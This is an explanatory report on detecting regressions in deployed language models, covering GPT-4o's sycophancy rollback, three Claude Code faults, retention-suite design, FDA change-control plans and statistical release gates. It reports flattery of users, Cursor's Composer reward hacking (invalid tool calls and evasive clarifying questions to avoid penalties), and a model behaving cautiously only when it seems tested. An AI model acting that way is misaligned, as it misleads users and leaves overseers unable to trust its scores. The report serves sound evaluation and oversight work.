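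OpenAI afterwards committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and announce even subtle updates.

Published results suggest that OpenAI followed through on measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that, on a sycophancy test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so some improvement on a similar test would be expected from any successful training. Early tests with real users are more persuasive. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common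 among free users and 75% less common among paying users, though OpenAI calls these figures preliminary.

OpenAI has since extended such comparisons to other behaviour. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on new tests, including one for emotional reliance. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates in advance how often a later model would produce disallowed content in real use. Earlier OpenAI research found that such estimates could predict whether a model would cause very large increases in this content. Smaller increases might still go unnoticed, and the estimates do not cover flattery or tone.

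### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits a user's code. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. The symptoms differed widely depending on when people used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, attributes the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the models.

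None of these changes altered a model's weights, and customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The case is therefore evidence about how developers detect faults, but not about forgetting.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium because some users had waited so long at the high setting that the tool seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted this trade-off. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the change inside the tool and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

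The second change was meant to save time and money when a user returned to an old session. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. From 26 March, if a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, which users experienced as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. The deletions also made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

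Anthropic did not catch the bug in human or automated code reviews, in several kinds of automated test, or in its staff's everyday use. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and normally 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

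This score fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two successive Claude models, so the drop is less likely to be one of those expected by chance in a broad set of evaluations. The test also separated the effect of the instruction from that of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released on the same day. A user who noticed a difference on 16 April could not tell whether the new model or the new prompt was responsible.

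Only the first two of the three changes were active together, from 26 March to 7 April. Between 10 and 16 April, an up-to-date copy of the program contained none of them. But the changes affected different groups of users at different times, and Anthropic says the combined result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first its staff had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

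The deletion bug affected only some sessions, so an average over all sessions would have diluted its effect. Separate results for sessions with and without an idle period would have shown the full loss and suggested where to look for the cause.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a longer trial period and a gradual release. More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. The company is also improving its automated code review. When given the faulty code changes and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

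### How quickly people noticed, and what would have helped

The three cases contain five separate faults, since each of the changes to Claude Code had its own cause and its own repair.

| Fault | Time until repair | First sign of trouble | Test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature metaphors | About 4 months until OpenAI retired the personality; the habit continued in GPT-5.5 | Complaints about tone, and a researcher who noticed the words | Word counts compared between versions, divided by personality |
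| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 4 days until the rollback began | Testers' unease before release | A sycophancy test on ordinary conversations |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 days | Slightly worse internal results before release | Separate scores for the hardest tasks |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 days | User complaints | A long session with an idle hour, in the public version |
| Limits on text length | 4 days | A broader evaluation run after release | The same evaluation run before release |

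For two of the five faults, sycophancy and lower reasoning effort, the company had some warning before release and released the change anyway. A better test might have made the warning harder to dismiss, but the companies also had to decide how much regression to accept. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence addresses that decision.

The faults also differed in how easily the developer could undo them. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o within about a day, and Anthropic could reverse a setting or a line of text. But the creature habit had already entered the training data and the weights of the next model, so retiring the personality that started it was not enough to remove it. Developers therefore have a reason to check the answers they plan to reuse as training data, as well as the models that wrote them.

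Most of the tests in the last column are obvious only in hindsight. Before November 2025, nobody at OpenAI had a reason to put "goblin" on a list of words to watch. Comparing all word frequencies between two versions could have found the increase without such a list, but it would also turn up many harmless changes to sort through. The other tests require a developer to have thought of sycophancy, or of a session left idle for an hour. Adding a fault to the retention suite after it has occurred protects only against its return.

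These cases can't show how often deployed models develop such faults or how long they usually last. There are only three reports, each written by the company involved, and two come from the same company. Faults that nobody notices go unreported, so the published cases probably overrepresent those that users can easily see. The disagreement between OpenAI and the *Times* also shows that a company's account of its own warnings may be incomplete.

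### What user complaints can establish

Complaints helped to uncover the creature metaphors and prompted Anthropic's investigation, but they are weak evidence that a model has declined. In the Claude Code case, they can be checked against the dates of the faults, which Anthropic later published. If the three changes explained every complaint, the reported problems should have begun no earlier than 4 March and ended by 20 April.

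Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, said that Claude Code had become less effective since around February. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes her evidence, which was more systematic than most and covered more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls. Cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

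Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to her claim that the model's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. He said an update that month had hidden the model's reasoning from users and left it out of the transcripts stored on their computers, without changing how much the model reasoned, so anyone who analysed those transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But he also said that from 9 February the model had set the length of its own reasoning, which could have shortened it in some sessions. An earlier decline therefore remains possible, and Anthropic's three changes would not explain it.

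The count of times Claude gave up early is better evidence because it does not depend on seeing the model's reasoning. Its timing also fits the lower effort setting. But a daily count rises when a team uses the tool more, so a count per session would be more informative.

Other complaints came after Anthropic had reversed all three changes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a user who said on or after 23 April, in response to the company's explanation, that the tool had been barely usable for the past couple of days. Another fault may have remained, but the user may also have had harder tasks that week or paid more attention to mistakes after weeks of reports about them.

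Outside measurements do not establish how large the decline was. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 3%, which measures the effect of one instruction on one evaluation. Interpreting Kennedy's figure would require knowing whether his team repeated the same tasks under the same conditions. The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers showed how much such details can matter, even when a score really has fallen.

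Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, a company that checks code for security flaws. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These are different models, and their rates differ by only one or two points. To measure how Claude Code changed that spring, Veracode would have had to run one model on the same tasks before and after each change to the program.

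## How a retention suite is built and used to block an update

Several of the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic reached users because no test covered the behaviour that had changed. No suite can cover everything a language model does, so developers have to choose what to test, and training experiments give some guidance on where losses are likely. They also have to keep the tests stable, so that a lower score means the model has changed. Before they see the results, they have to decide how large a loss will block an update.

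### Choosing the categories

An update is more likely to cause losses in material that its training data leave out. Test items drawn from those data are convenient, because the developers already have them and know the right answers, but they mainly measure whether the model has learned the new material.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured this with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each biological term a numbered identifier. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 terms, withheld another 400, and tested the model after each of 20 passes through the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model knew the identifiers of only 43 of the 800 terms, 22 in the training set and 21 in the withheld set. During training, it got 24 of those 43 identifiers wrong at least once.

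At any given point, the model was about 90% less likely to start getting a known term wrong if that term was in the training set (a hazard ratio of 0.10). This figure is an average over the whole run and is based on very few facts. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.32, which corresponds to a reduction of between 68% and 97%. A fact counted as lost the first time the model got it wrong, even if the model later answered correctly.

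An average over the withheld terms could have hidden these losses, because at some point in training the model gave the right identifier for 22 withheld terms it had not known before, about as many as the 21 it knew at the start. A developer also cannot assume that a model will keep well-known facts. How often an identifier appeared in medical papers did not clearly predict whether the model would keep it, although a study of 43 facts could easily miss such an effect.

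Some skills are also more easily lost than others. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,000 invented news passages about changes in the world. The models had already gone through post-training, the later stages of development that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The table gives the scores for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. "Other skills" is the average of four tests of general reasoning and knowledge, and the last column gives scores on a quiz about the news passages.

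| Version | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code | Other skills | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 57.2 | 27.4 | 56.1 | 39.7 | |
| After post-training | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 | 41.7 | 15.5 |
| After fine-tuning on the news | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 | 39.9 | 40.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered instruction following by 14.9 points, mathematics by 25.4 and code by 9.2, but lowered the other skills by less than two points on average. Post-training had improved those three skills the most, and fine-tuning erased the entire gain in mathematics. A suite made from the news passages would have shown a 25-point improvement and no loss.

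Across the seven tests, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 for this model, 0.98 and 0.94 for two others, and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Each correlation uses only seven data points. The gain and the loss are also both calculated from the post-trained model's score, so a score that was high by luck would inflate both. But many of the gains exceeded 20 points, which is too large for luck to explain most of the pattern.

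The losses also depend on the new data. When Padmanabhan and colleagues used biomedical documents instead of news, Qwen3-8B improved slightly in instruction following, mathematics and code. They attribute the generally milder losses with these documents to the models already knowing the subject better.

A developer can therefore start by comparing the model's scores before and after post-training, and give more test items to the skills that improved most. A small trial update on the actual data can then show which skills get worse. Behaviour that is especially important to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests, needs its own category whatever the trial shows.

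### Freezing the tests

After choosing the categories, the developers freeze the items and store the reference version's outputs, ideally several answers to each item. They should also keep the reference version's weights, because they may need to run it again. A company that rents a model can't keep the weights, so the stored outputs may be its only record of the old version once the provider withdraws it.

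As Cacioli's results suggested, a retention suite built only from items the old version got right can show a loss that isn't real. If the old version has an 80% chance of getting each item right and developers keep the items it got right on one run, its recorded baseline is 100%, but it would score about 80% on a second run. Developers can avoid this by choosing items on one run and measuring the baseline on a new one.

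Developers can also write tests based on past incidents. A single prompt copied from a complaint is too narrow, because a fix may work only for that prompt. For the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, a useful test category would contain sessions with idle periods of different lengths, followed by questions that Claude could answer only if it remembered why it had made earlier edits.

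Part of the suite should stay hidden from the people who train the model. In the gene-ontology study, training on some terms protected those terms, but the model still got other terms from the same catalogue wrong. Developers who respond to a failed test by adding suite items to the training data may likewise protect those items without protecting the ability they test. This has probably happened if the score on the visible items holds while the score on the hidden items falls.

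Developers can also overfit to a suite without training on it, by using its scores to choose between versions. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose some of their models by scores on three benchmarks and then reported retention on the same benchmarks, which probably makes retention look slightly better than it would on new questions. A hidden portion of the suite also becomes less reliable when used this way, so developers need to replace some of it from time to time.

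An ability can weaken before any answer changes, so developers should also store the margins on multiple-choice items. For free text, they can store the log-probability each version gives to the reference version's answer. With a closed model, they can use the share of correct answers over repeated tries as a rougher substitute.

Scores also depend on the prompt, the grader and the decoding settings, which are the rules for picking each next token. In the gene-ontology study, the model initially got about 380 withheld terms wrong when it always chose the most probable token. For 40 of these, it gave the right identifier at least once in 50 random samples. Changing the decoding settings could therefore change a model's score even if its weights stayed the same.

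If the developers have to change a prompt, a setting or a grader, they should rerun the old version with that change. Suppose the old version scored 82% under the old grader, and the new version scores 78% under a stricter one. If the old version scores 77% under the stricter grader, the new version is one point better, even though comparing the original scores would show a four-point loss. The developers also need to rerun the old version when the grader is a language model and its provider updates it.

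### The gate

Before they test an update, the developers set a tolerance $m_c$ for each category $c$, the largest loss they will accept. The measured change $d_c$ is the new version's score minus the reference version's. Because chance affects both scores, $d_c$ comes with a range of plausible values from $L_c$ to $U_c$, which narrows as the number of items and repeated answers grows. The gate then works as follows:

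1. Run the new version on the whole suite, including the hidden portion. Rerun the reference version if anything other than the model has changed.
2. Calculate $d_c$ and its range for every category.
3. Reject the update if $U_c < -m_c$ in any category, which means that even the smallest plausible loss is too large.
4. Pass the update if $L_c \geq -m_c$ in every category, which means that even the largest plausible loss is acceptable.
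5. Otherwise, hold the update, collect more answers in the uncertain categories and decide again.
6. Release an update that passes to a small share of users, and compare their results with those of users who still have the old version before releasing it more widely.
7. Restore the old version if a measure crosses a limit set before the release.
8. Log every decision and every waiver, meaning any release that breaks these rules.

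Here is an invented example with a tolerance of five points in each category.

| Category | Measured change | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | −1 | −3 to +1 | Pass |
| Writing code | −4 | −9 to +1 | Hold |
| Exact output format | −12 | −16 to −8 | Reject |

The developers would reject this update because of the loss in output format. Without that loss they would hold it, because the true loss in code could be as large as nine points even though the measured loss is within the tolerance. They should limit the number of extra answers in advance, because if they keep sampling until a category passes, some harmful updates will eventually pass by chance.

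With a stricter tolerance, the model usually learns less from the update. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the version that learned the most new facts while losing no more than about five points in each of instruction following, mathematics and code. With ordinary fine-tuning, their chosen version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost 4.0 points in instruction following and 4.6 in mathematics, and gained 3.1 in code. It scored 36.3 on the new facts, compared with 40.9 without the limit. The limit reduced the gain in new knowledge by about a fifth and the loss in mathematics by about 21 points.

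But they did not apply the limit strictly. One version they accepted, a Qwen3-8B model trained with an older method, had lost 9.6 points in instruction following. A company might have good reason to release such a version, for example if it fixes a serious security flaw. The log should then show who accepted the loss, how large it was and when someone will review it. Otherwise, the next team may take the lower score as normal.

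Gradual release gives developers a chance to find faults the suite does not cover. They can roll back quickly only if they have kept the old prompts and serving software as well as the old weights. They also need to keep the faulty version's answers out of later training data, as with ChatGPT's creature metaphors.

### Choosing the reference and retiring tests

A gate can use a rolling and a fixed reference together. For example, it could allow a category to lose up to two points in one update but no more than five in total since the fixed reference.

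A fixed reference becomes outdated when developers change the model's behaviour on purpose. They should retire or rewrite a test when the right answer has changed, but not just because the model has stopped giving it. If a company appoints a new chief executive, a question about who runs it needs a new answer, and the developers should rescore both versions of the model. If they decide that a medical assistant may answer questions about drug doses that it used to refuse, they should retire the refusal tests for those questions and keep the rest.

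The developers should list the affected tests before they run the update. If they retire a test only after the new version has failed it, they should log that as a waiver.

New facts also need their own tests, because a model may repeat a fact without being able to use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model replaces outdated beliefs, combines new facts with what it already knew and recognises gaps in its knowledge. It measures new learning, so it can only supplement a retention suite.

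### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a programming editor, can test several updates a day to its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains the model on users' reactions. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

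The whole round takes about five hours, which is short enough that Composer learns mostly from answers its current version wrote. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's answers would make a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in trials with users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give margins of error or state how many people took part. The figures are also averages, so they can't show whether the model got worse at some kinds of programming.

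Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward, a behavior called reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model must make a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

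In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. They say monitoring revealed the problem and do not mention the evaluation suites.

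A test that scores only the edits a model makes could show an improvement even when the model makes fewer correct edits. Suppose a model edits the code in 80 of 100 tasks and gets 72 of those edits correct, a success rate of 90%. After an update, it edits the code in only 40 of the tasks and gets 38 correct, or 95%. The score has risen by five points, but the number of correct edits has fallen by almost half. A suite should therefore also record how often a model edits, asks a question or makes an invalid call.

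Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to detect than a simulation does, because people who need working code will object when the model cheats. Their argument depends on whether the reward reflects what users want. The GPT-4o update showed that users may reward flattery. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is too soon for most people to discover a hidden security flaw.

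Frequent releases also make the choice of reference more important. Jackson and colleagues describe checking that an update is no worse than the previous version, but do not mention a fixed reference. At one release every five hours, Cursor could make more than 30 such comparisons in a week and still miss a gradual decline.

### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers can agree on rules for updates with a regulator in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, lets the manufacturer make listed changes without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined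 Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It also explains when a change still needs a new application, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan, but they must follow one once the FDA has authorised it. Under the December 2024 edition of the guidance, which the current edition replaced, departing from the plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law.

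A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA's 2024 edition recommends that the manufacturer fix the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and keep test data away from the model's developers. It also recommends that the manufacturer explain how it will prevent bias if it reuses test data. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.

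In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The manufacturer must show that sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software detects, stays within a stated margin of the original device's. Because each update is compared with the original, sensitivity can't fall by that margin again with every update.

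If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, but the guidance does not let it waive the failure. The manufacturer must also assess the combined effect of all the changes, because changes that look harmless individually can do damage together, as apparently happened with GPT-4o.

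A similar rule applies when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

These rules suit software with a narrow purpose. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Fine-tuning a general language model can affect any of its abilities, so its developers could not list every effect beforehand. They could still commit in advance to their tests, their tolerances and what they will do after a failure.

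### Models that learn while people use them

A retention suite can block an update only if there is a fixed version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed continuously during use. Safety evaluators test one version of a model, and their report stays valid as long as users get that version. If the model keeps learning, the report soon describes a version that nobody uses any more.

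The argument holds even without an attack. In one of its examples, an imaginary coding assistant refuses a request, and the user objects that the work is legitimate. Most users who object are telling the truth. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying people, it gradually refuses less often, even when the request is dangerous.

Constant testing would not fully solve the problem, because the model might also learn from the tests and become cautious only when a conversation resembles an evaluation. The developer can leave its own test conversations out of the training data, but it may not recognise test conversations from an outside evaluator who uses the public product.

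The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several remedies and acknowledges that none is fully developed. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and require a new evaluation if it drifts further. They could also replace one-time approval with continuous monitoring. Developers could log what the model learns, and separate the parts that control safety from the parts that keep learning. With better tools, they might check after every update batch whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact.

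To limit drift, developers would need a measure of it that predicts harm. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the new training text. They compared it with declines in instruction following and mathematics for two models and two sets of training data. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, so in some cases models that drifted further tended to forget less. Distance between weights was also an unreliable guide in the experiments with evolution strategies. Measuring drift on the retention suite's own items would at least track the behaviour developers want to keep.

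Separating the safety components might not be enough, because they would still depend on signals from the parts that keep learning. Masip and colleagues show that an unchanged readout can fail when the features it reads shift. Developers would therefore have to test the whole model even if they froze the parts responsible for safety.

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for the most advanced models. Composer is an intermediate case because it learns from its users, but Cursor tests each version before release and keeps the weights fixed until the next one. Cursor's tests can keep up with the release schedule, but an outside evaluation that took a week could be more than 30 versions out of date when it appeared. The evaluators would have to state which version they had tested and agree with Cursor on how much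 change would require a new evaluation.

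## The statistics of deciding whether an update passes

For each category, the gate in the previous section compares a range of plausible changes with a tolerance. If a category has few items, the range is often too wide to show whether the change is within the tolerance. If developers ignore how many categories they test, or how often they have used the same questions, the gate will be wrong more often than they expect.

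### Small categories

Suppose an update causes 8 negative and 3 positive flips in a category of 100 items, so the score falls by five points. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how easily chance could produce such a result. It ignores the 89 items on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the update made the model neither better nor worse, each of the 11 flips was equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability that 11 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3:

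$$p = 2\sum_{i=8}^{11}\binom{11}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{11} = \frac{464}{2048} \approx 0.23$$

Chance would produce such a split almost a quarter of the time. With 400 items and the same proportions (32 and 12), the score would again fall by five points, but the p-value would be about 0.004.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of this test to check compressed language models. It counts only splits towards harm, which halves both p-values. Comparing the versions item by item is more sensitive than comparing two overall scores, because the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. The standard error of the change is

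$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{N}}$$

where $f$ is the share of items that flip in either direction, $d$ is the change in the score and $N$ is the number of items. In the 100-item example it is 3.3 points. When about half the answers are right and 10% flip, a developer who treated the two scores as unrelated would overestimate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

With enough items, the test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B on about 20,000 items, then again with part of its working memory stored less precisely. Accuracy fell by 0.29 percentage points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. When they reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model, or moved it to other hardware or software, rounding errors flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers but did not significantly reduce its accuracy.

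One study recommends leaving out items that are unlikely to flip, since they take time to run and do not affect the test. To find them, the researchers ran the model ten times on each of about 12,000 exam questions, with some randomness, and dropped the questions it always or never answered correctly. The 6,807 questions they kept contained 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. Compression usually changes a model only slightly, but further training can destroy an ability that the old version had mastered, so a retention suite should keep some of the questions that the old version always answered correctly.

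### Why finding no drop is not enough

A gate that rejects only statistically significant drops would pass the update tested on 100 items, because the p-value is 0.23. Yet the 95% range for the true change runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of one. The gate is also easier to pass when a category has fewer items. With ten items, the new version could lose five correct answers, gain none and still pass, because the two-sided p-value would be 0.06.

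A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true loss is at least as large as the tolerance $m$. The update passes only if the data refute this. With a 5% risk of error, the rule is approximately

$$d - 1.645 \times SE \geq -m$$

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two rules. In one calculation, an update truly loses 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. A gate that blocks updates only for statistically significant harm releases this one 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority gate releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

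A statistically significant drop can also pass the non-inferiority test. In the 400-item example, the drop is significant, and the range for the non-inferiority test runs from a loss of 7.7 points to a loss of 2.3. The update would pass with a tolerance of ten points, but the result would be inconclusive with a tolerance of five.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses that researchers should fix the tolerance before they see the data. Otherwise they could pass any update by setting the tolerance just above the measured loss. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims about compressed models, shows how easy it is to confuse a measured difference with a tolerance. Its plan needed an amendment because some verdicts had treated a source's reported difference as a tolerance the source had chosen.

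These calculations also assume that items flip independently. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) covers evaluation on items that come in related groups, or clusters. Suppose the 100 items are five questions about each of 20 documents, and flips within a document have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard correction, they carry only as much information as $100/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) \approx 33$ independent items.

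### Many categories

If developers run 50 independent tests for harm at the 5% level, a harmless update will cause 2.5 false alarms on average. The probability of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. A team that blocked every update that raised an alarm would block almost all updates, so it would probably start ignoring the alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 categories must reach a p-value of 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real losses harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula for the probability of detecting a true loss $\delta$:

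$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{f}} - z\right)$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5% and 3.09 at 0.1%. For a category of 100 items with a true loss of ten points and flips on 18% of the items, the correction lowers the chance of detection from 76% to 23%. The category would need about 260 items to restore it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, and allows more false alarms when there are also more real ones.

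Another option is to combine the categories into one test. Kübler and colleagues pool all the flips, which works best when a loss is spread across categories. They also test the worst category, using simulation to find how often chance alone would produce a worst category at least that bad. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy fell by only 0.11 points and the pooled test was not significant ($p = 0.21$), but the worst-category test was ($p = 0.014$). This could still be a false alarm, because they applied several tests to each of ten variants of this model.

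A non-inferiority gate needs no such correction if an update must pass in every category. A harmful update would have to pass the test in a category it has harmed, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Adding categories makes it harder to pass. Correcting a gate that tests for significant harm makes it easier to pass, because stricter tests detect less harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 categories with 512 items each, one of which had lost 2.2 points against a tolerance of two. The corrected harm test released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority gate in 2.6%. This loss was barely over the limit, so the harm test would do better against a larger one.

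The non-inferiority gate can block good updates. If a harmless update has a 95% chance of passing in each of 50 independent categories, it has only an 8% chance of passing in all of them. When Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run because there were too few test data to show that the new one was safe. In some of these experiments, the new model's average accuracy had improved.

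### Slow decline

With a rolling reference, where each update is compared with the one before it, a tolerance of one point permits a loss of 20 points over 20 updates. Researchers who test drugs call this bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined the same danger in software that diagnoses patients.

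In the simulations, manufacturers kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic model. An acceptable version was at most five points worse than the reference in either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and better in at least one. The policies differed mainly in the choice of reference. The table gives the final sensitivity in two simulations. Specificity followed nearly the same pattern.

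| Policy | Reference | Proposals steadily worsen | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, no changes allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | None, every change allowed | | 71.1% |
| Reset | Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposal made the model 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. The Reset policy approved about nine of these changes, and the model lost about seven points on both measures. In the second simulation, the proposals improved the model for 15 rounds, then alternated between declines and recoveries. The Baseline policy did much worse than Reset because, once the model was well above its original level, Baseline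 allowed almost any decline that kept the model above that level.

Comparing each update with the original version therefore limits the loss from that version but does not protect later gains. If a category's score rises from 70% to 80%, a one-point tolerance against the original still lets it fall to 69%. The BAC policy avoids both problems by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far, including the best. This resembles the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues, which also starts from the best earlier score.

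BAC is named after the "bad approval count", the number of approved versions that are unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The policy guarantees that the expected count in any window of a chosen length stays below a chosen limit, which was 0.2 bad approvals in 15 rounds in the simulations. Each new proposal uses part of this error budget, and that part becomes available again when the proposal's tests drop out of the window. A variant called BABR also adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so it can approve changes faster while the model is improving.

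Enforcing these guarantees delays good updates. When manufacturers proposed a large improvement in every round, BAC reached almost the same final sensitivity as approving everything, but its average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for approving everything. The guarantees also depend on the patient population staying constant. In a simulation where the ranking of the models changed over time, BAC's final sensitivity was 63.3%, 14 points below that of a model that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops policies for changing populations.

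The highest of many scores is usually partly luck, so a new version can look worse than the best earlier one even when it is equally good. If measurement error has a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions will score about 3.7 points too high on average. Developers can remove this bias by retesting that version on new items and using the new score for the comparison.

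### Reusing the same tests

Feng and colleagues test every update a manufacturer proposes on data collected after the proposal. A retention suite usually has the same questions from one update to the next, so developers who use its scores to choose between versions can overfit to it.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example from prediction competitions in which participants see their scores on a hidden test set. A participant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on the hidden test even though they are built from random guesses. A rough calculation suggests that with 4,000 test items, 200 random submissions would raise the score to about 55%.

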